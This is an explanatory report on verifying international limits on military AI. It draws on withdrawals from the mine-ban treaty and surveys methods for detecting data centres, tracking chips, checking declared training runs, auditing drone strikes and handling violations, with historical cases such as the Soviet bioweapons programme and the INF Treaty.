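| Parliament | Vote in 2025 | For leaving | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 16 | 66 | 14 |
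| Lithuania | May 8 | 107 | 0 |
| Estonia | June 4 | 81 | 1 |
| Finland | June 19 | 157 | 18 |
| Poland | June 25 | 413 | 15 |

Across the five parliaments, 824 members voted to leave and 48 to stay. After giving the six months' notice the treaty requires, the Baltic states lawfully left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed more than a million mines, which it would have to replace to restore the same defences.

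Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a member at war when its six-month notice period ends has to remain until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which doesn't provide for suspension. A rule against leaving in wartime may therefore do little to bind a state that believes its survival is at stake.

Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the treaty, so a threat alone doesn't determine whether a state leaves. However, Norway's border is short and remote, and the Baltic states have far less room to retreat.

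These votes support a modest version of the arms-race objection. The five countries kept to the treaty for years while Russia stayed outside it, and they decided to leave only after Russia invaded Ukraine. A limit on military AI could likewise last through a long peace and then collapse within a few months of a serious threat. It would also be quicker to reverse, since an army can reinstall software much faster than Finland can replace its mines.

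Lawmakers could prepare for this by letting members suspend part of a treaty instead of leaving it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might allow a threatened state to use unsupervised drones against armoured vehicles in a marked border zone, but still forbid their use against people or near towns. Russia's neighbours might have stayed in a mine treaty with a similar exception. But when the United States asked for such an exception for Korea in 1997, the other negotiators refused because they feared that every government with a dangerous border would want one too.

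## How states could check each other's military AI

At a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Until they do, neither army can tell whether the other is complying.

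Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors of missiles and warships can mostly count large objects, but inspectors of military AI would often have to find out what a program can do or what someone did with it.

### Why compliance is hard to see

A supervised drone and an unsupervised one may differ only in their control software (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*), or even in a single setting (Kallenborn 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

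Inspectors could confirm on Monday that 200 drones at an air base wait for an operator's approval before they attack, and technicians could load a different version of the program on Tuesday. The drones would look the same, but the inspectors' report would be out of date. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited military think tank, warns that an inspection gives only a snapshot because crews can sometimes swap both the payload and the software.

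Altmann thinks armies would refuse to show inspectors their control software. He points out that a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, nuclear inspectors could tell some missile types apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

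### Finding large data centres

General-purpose models leave more physical traces, because training one takes thousands of chips that draw power and give off heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. They measure size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

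A centre with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Only a few hundred to about 1,300 known data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the container. Investigators also need the electricity company's help to see its records, whereas a state can observe a rival by satellite without permission.

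The size of the cap affects how easily outsiders can check compliance. Under the European Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.3 million chip-days, while training one with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 23,000.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Satellites mostly detect it | 233 days | 2.3 days |
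| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 6.4 years | 23 days |
| 100 | No distinctive exterior | 64 years | 233 days |

A state that broke a training cap of 10²⁶ operations would probably need a data centre large enough for other states to see. A cap of 10²⁴ would require much closer control of small clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its limit at 10²⁴ and would require monitoring of clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100 chips. Each time lawmakers lower a cap to keep up with better algorithms, compliance becomes harder to check.

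The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every centre above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A satellite image shows little about what a data centre is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of buildings. That is practical for new chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

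Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could fill about 35 clusters of 28,000 chips, and each cluster could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

A chip could help prove where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States try this method on its export controls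 first, so that governments have some experience with it before relying on it in a treaty.

### Checking what the chips have done

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the training runs a state declares are genuine and permitted, and that the state has no undeclared runs.

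To prove that it declared a training run accurately, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would pick a few of these intervals, repeat the training on computers both sides trust, and check whether training from one saved copy produces the next. They would also compare the declared total with what the hardware could have done. In 23 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the declared run accounts for 6 × 10²⁴, the hardware's owner would have to explain the other 40%.

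Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence, which they call layers: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

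*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring as usable now. Software that recognises AI training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy, but only when cloud companies cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who wants to mislead it.

Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way don't exist yet. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install them in enough data centres. A treaty signed today could hardly rely on them before the early 2030s.

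Recent technical work is also at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher measured the electric current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip to check whether the chip was doing the work its owner declared. A real data centre has thousands of chips, and its owner may be a government with strong reasons to hide what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart add that highly capable AI could make verification much harder.

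The draft treaty requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't determine, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. That would work technically, but an army is unlikely to accept it for computers that plan its supply convoys.

Like compute caps, these methods work mainly for large models. The RAND paper covers work that takes thousands of chips several months, and it says that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

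### Watching tests, attacks and the people involved

Weapons trials can reveal some of a drone's abilities. Observers who see a swarm continue its attack after its radio link is cut know it can do so, but not seeing this doesn't rule the ability out, because the army may not have demonstrated it. ICRAC (2018), a committee of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons, argues that states would find it hard to hide the large-scale activity a weapons programme involves. That seems right for a new type of weapon, but much less so for a software change to an existing one.

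Altmann's solution is to check attacks afterwards, an idea he and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013. For each strike, the control station would record what the operator saw, her hands on the controls, the commands and the names of those responsible. The drone would keep its own record. Software would then turn each recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.

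An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. It couldn't reconstruct the recordings from them, so a leak would give an enemy almost nothing. Months later, the organisation would choose some attacks, either at random or because it suspected something, and ask for the original recordings. If a recording produces the same hash as before, nobody has changed it since the army made the hash.

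This is a good way to protect military secrets, and the software already exists. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the original recording was genuine, and inspectors can't request the record of an attack they don't know about. Altmann concedes that researchers still have to study systematically how states could cheat. The treaty would also have to define adequate human control, because a genuine video might show an operator approving thirty targets in a minute.

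Wreckage gives investigators evidence outside the attacker's control. Kallenborn notes that a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly operated on its own, while the absence of a specialised AI chip strongly suggests that a drone did not. Very fast reactions and very large swarms can also suggest autonomy, although a swarm may just be following a programmed route. Military drones often use encryption or self-destruct, so investigators may recover little.

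Insiders can report violations that no sensor would detect, such as a secret order to switch off human approval. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Such programmes may therefore be more likely to expose the training of a frontier model, which takes a large staff, than a changed setting on a drone, which may take one technician.

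| Method | What it can show | Limit it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | That a large data centre exists | Capability |
| Chip sales and inventories | Who has enough chips to train a large model | Capability |
| Declared training runs | How much computing a model took | Capability |
| Data centre inspections | Whether the chips and records match the declaration | Capability |
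| Weapon tests | Some of what a weapon can do | Capability |
| Records of attacks | Whether an operator approved the target | Use |
| Recovered drones | Whether a drone could take commands or choose targets | Both |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | Both |

The methods for checking limits on how military AI is used mostly produce evidence only after fighting starts. In peacetime, a state that has promised to keep people in control of its drones can show its rivals training manuals and exercises, but it can't prove what it will do in a war.

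### When inspections expose too much

Giving inspectors more access generally helps them find more, but it also helps spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a state would probably be caught if it cheated, but not so much that its rival would gain more by using the information for an attack or an arms build-up than by keeping the agreement.

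Suppose one government wants at least a 75% chance of detecting a violation, and the other believes that any access giving more than a 50% chance would expose its defences. No level of access satisfies both, so they will go on arming even if each would prefer a deal.

Their cases support the argument. Britain and its rivals could limit battleships between the world wars because spies could see the ships under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also make, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no forbidden weapons left, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow him.

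A cap on training seems hard to verify at a military data centre. Inspectors would want to see the chips, the network and the records of each training run, but the same computers might hold intelligence reports, war plans and tools for breaking into enemy networks. Even a power meter could reveal a sudden increase in military planning. If an inspector copied the model, her government would acquire the capability the agreement was meant to limit.

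Civilian data centres contain fewer military secrets than military ones, so states could open them to inspectors more safely. Inspecting private developers' training runs would also cover much of the AI an army can get, though it wouldn't show how the army modified a model later.

Negotiators can also limit what inspectors learn. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on limited inspections. For one missile factory, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A similar device for AI might show only whether a data centre had exceeded its compute limit. Both sides would have to trust the device, since it could secretly send other data to the rival or be tampered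 with by the host.

A neutral inspection agency could help, but Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Governments may also exaggerate the security risk of inspections. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. A parliament whose defence ministry rejects inspections on security grounds should ask for details.

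Democracies face an extra difficulty because rivals can already learn a great deal from their budgets, hearings and newspapers. During the Cold War, American officials believed this openness put the United States at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections while the Soviet Union resisted. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make such rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Rivals that expect deception then choose intensive verification.

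Foreign inspections of private data centres would need domestic legislation too. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials seek a warrant if a company refuses entry. It also lets the President block an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would probably want the same exception for AI, and other governments would then want it for themselves.

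### How quickly cheating pays off

Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of discovering a violation each month, and success in one month doesn't depend on the others. It has a 90% chance of missing the violation each month, so over a year:

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

| Time before the violation pays off | Chance that the rival finds it first |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% |
| 3 months | 27% |
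| 12 months | 72% |
| 24 months | 92% |

A state that needed two years to build a secret data centre would probably be discovered before it gained anything, but one that loaded forbidden software onto its drones a month before an invasion probably would not. In the earlier two-state example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reached 75%. Here, it takes about 13 months to reach that level.

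Using several methods together shortens the time it takes to detect a violation. Three independent checks, each with a 10% chance of finding a violation in a given month, would together find it 27% of the time within one month and 61% of the time within three. Real checks are rarely independent, though. For example, a government that frightens its scientists weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

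More checks also mean more false alarms. If a method has a 2% chance each month of wrongly flagging an honest state, that state has about a 22% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Governments need that error rate before they treat an alarm as proof.

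### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has never had inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Between signing the treaty in 1972 and ratifying it in 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. The wider Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

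In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions the following year, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders couldn't examine the plant. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme.

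American and British teams visited several sites in 1991. Russia admitted the violation the next year and agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years and never included its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the convention. It argued that inspections would put government and business secrets at risk without reliably catching violators.

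Like AI, biology has both civilian and military uses, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Inspectors might have made the Soviet bioweapons programme smaller or more expensive to hide, but they might not have found it. Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In both countries an insider revealed what outside monitoring had missed, which is a strong reason for an AI treaty to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

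### What follows a violation

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how states could respond. The INF Treaty shows what governments can do next. Its inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In December 2017 the American government imposed trade restrictions on two Russian companies and announced research on a similar missile of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile about two weeks later.

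The process took five years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to avoid confronting violators because it wants to protect the agreement. The INF case partly supports this, although American officials also spent some of that time trying to get Russia to comply again. Five years would be far too long for AI, because a state could replace its forbidden software many times in that period.

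Protesting a violation is easy, but it may persuade few governments if the accuser has to keep its best evidence secret. Sanctions work better when the violator still has something to lose. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with.

Matching a violation removes the violator's advantage but can also leave both sides less able to check compliance. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States withheld its own data and inspections in return, so both sides knew less about each other. Withdrawing from a treaty in response to a violation goes further, because it frees the violator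 from every remaining obligation.

Governments also have to decide whether a breach was deliberate. As in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. An accident with an autonomous system could look like an attack, and the other side might have only minutes to decide. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

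In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before the two countries could report AI incidents to each other, they would have to make their own AI companies report serious ones and then agree on which to share. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An army that reported an unauthorised attack by one of its drones, for example, might also reveal how to make the drone's software fail.
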